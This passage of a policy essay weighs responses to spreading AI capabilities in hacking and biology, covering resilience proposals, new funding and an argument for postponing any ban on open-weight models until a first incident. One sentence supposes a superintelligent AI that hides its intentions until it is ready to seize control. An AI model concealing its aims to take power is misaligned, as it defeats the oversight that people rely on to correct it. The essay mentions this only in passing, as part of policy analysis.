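If nobody can keep a fixed ability scarce for long, the remaining choice is how to use the delay. For hacking, Toner suggests a large programme to teach power companies and similar operators what is coming, help for firms that build defensive tools with the best models, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for risky materials, developing drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and watching more closely for new diseases. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches. IAPS makes more specific proposals for hacking, including a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment and public payments to people who find and fix flaws in open-source software.

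In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known germs, so Toner thought the buffer for that ability had already begun. Companies have since put safeguards on their own models, but open models of about that general level are now available to everyone. Governments have used the time far less well, and the United States has cut its mRNA vaccine work.

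Kapoor and Narayanan make the broader case for resilience. Their best example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they knew their own systems better and had money to run the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

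The comparison with fuzzers may be too optimistic for today's models. A fuzzer usually reports a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether and how it can be exploited. GLM-5.3 can do much of that work. Defenders also have to write and install the fixes, and repairs have not sped up as much as discovery has.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put resilience at the centre of a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and attribute this to the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities have to act on it. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order,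 and it is more satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

Preparation is starting to attract money. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That is more than four times what Congress set aside for medicines after the 2001 letter attacks, before adjusting for inflation. But committed money has not necessarily been spent, and a foundation can't make a hospital replace its equipment.

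Preparation would be least effective against a danger that behaved like a fission bomb, since nobody has found a good way to defend a city from one in 81 years. Even then, some of what Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would be useful, because it protects the inputs that limit an attacker. Screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials are forms of non-proliferation, applied to goods that, unlike AI, do not become four times cheaper every year. If an AI ability proved as harmless as an old supercomputer, some of the money spent on preparation would have been wasted. But hospitals with up-to-date computers would still be safer from ordinary criminals, and cleaner indoor air would still reduce ordinary flu.

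Toner admits that preparation may fail if AI improves very fast, especially if several new threats arrive together. In that case, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### Waiting for the first incident

Alexander would put off a fight over banning open weights until something goes wrong. He expects open-weight AI to prove unsustainable eventually, but he is neutral about it for now and sees value in people owning the AI they depend on instead of using it on a company's terms. He thinks its supporters are too strong and too convinced to beat in advance, and that trying would use up influence needed for other causes. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that wants to seize control, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready and there might be no small first incident.

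For hacking, his advice fits the evidence fairly well. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, and the government to panic and ban open models long before the internet collapses. GLM-5.3 and the October wave of disclosures have not led to a ban. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) still discussed one as a hypothetical in early November. The damage may have been bearable so far, or governments may be slower to react than he thinks.

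His plan also depends on a ban still being useful when it comes, and a ban cannot remove models people already have. As in his biological example, suppose that the first recognised attack comes when open models make attacks twice as effective, and that this multiplier doubles every four months. The table shows how much more effective the best public model would make attacks by the time a ban took effect.

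| Time from first attack to a working ban | Effect of models already public |
|---|---|
| 45 days | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 16 times |
| 2 years | 128 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times |

Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a very fast reaction is possible. But that law applied to things the US government could control. A working ban on open weights would need China's agreement, and the Chinese government might not share the US government's fear after an attack.
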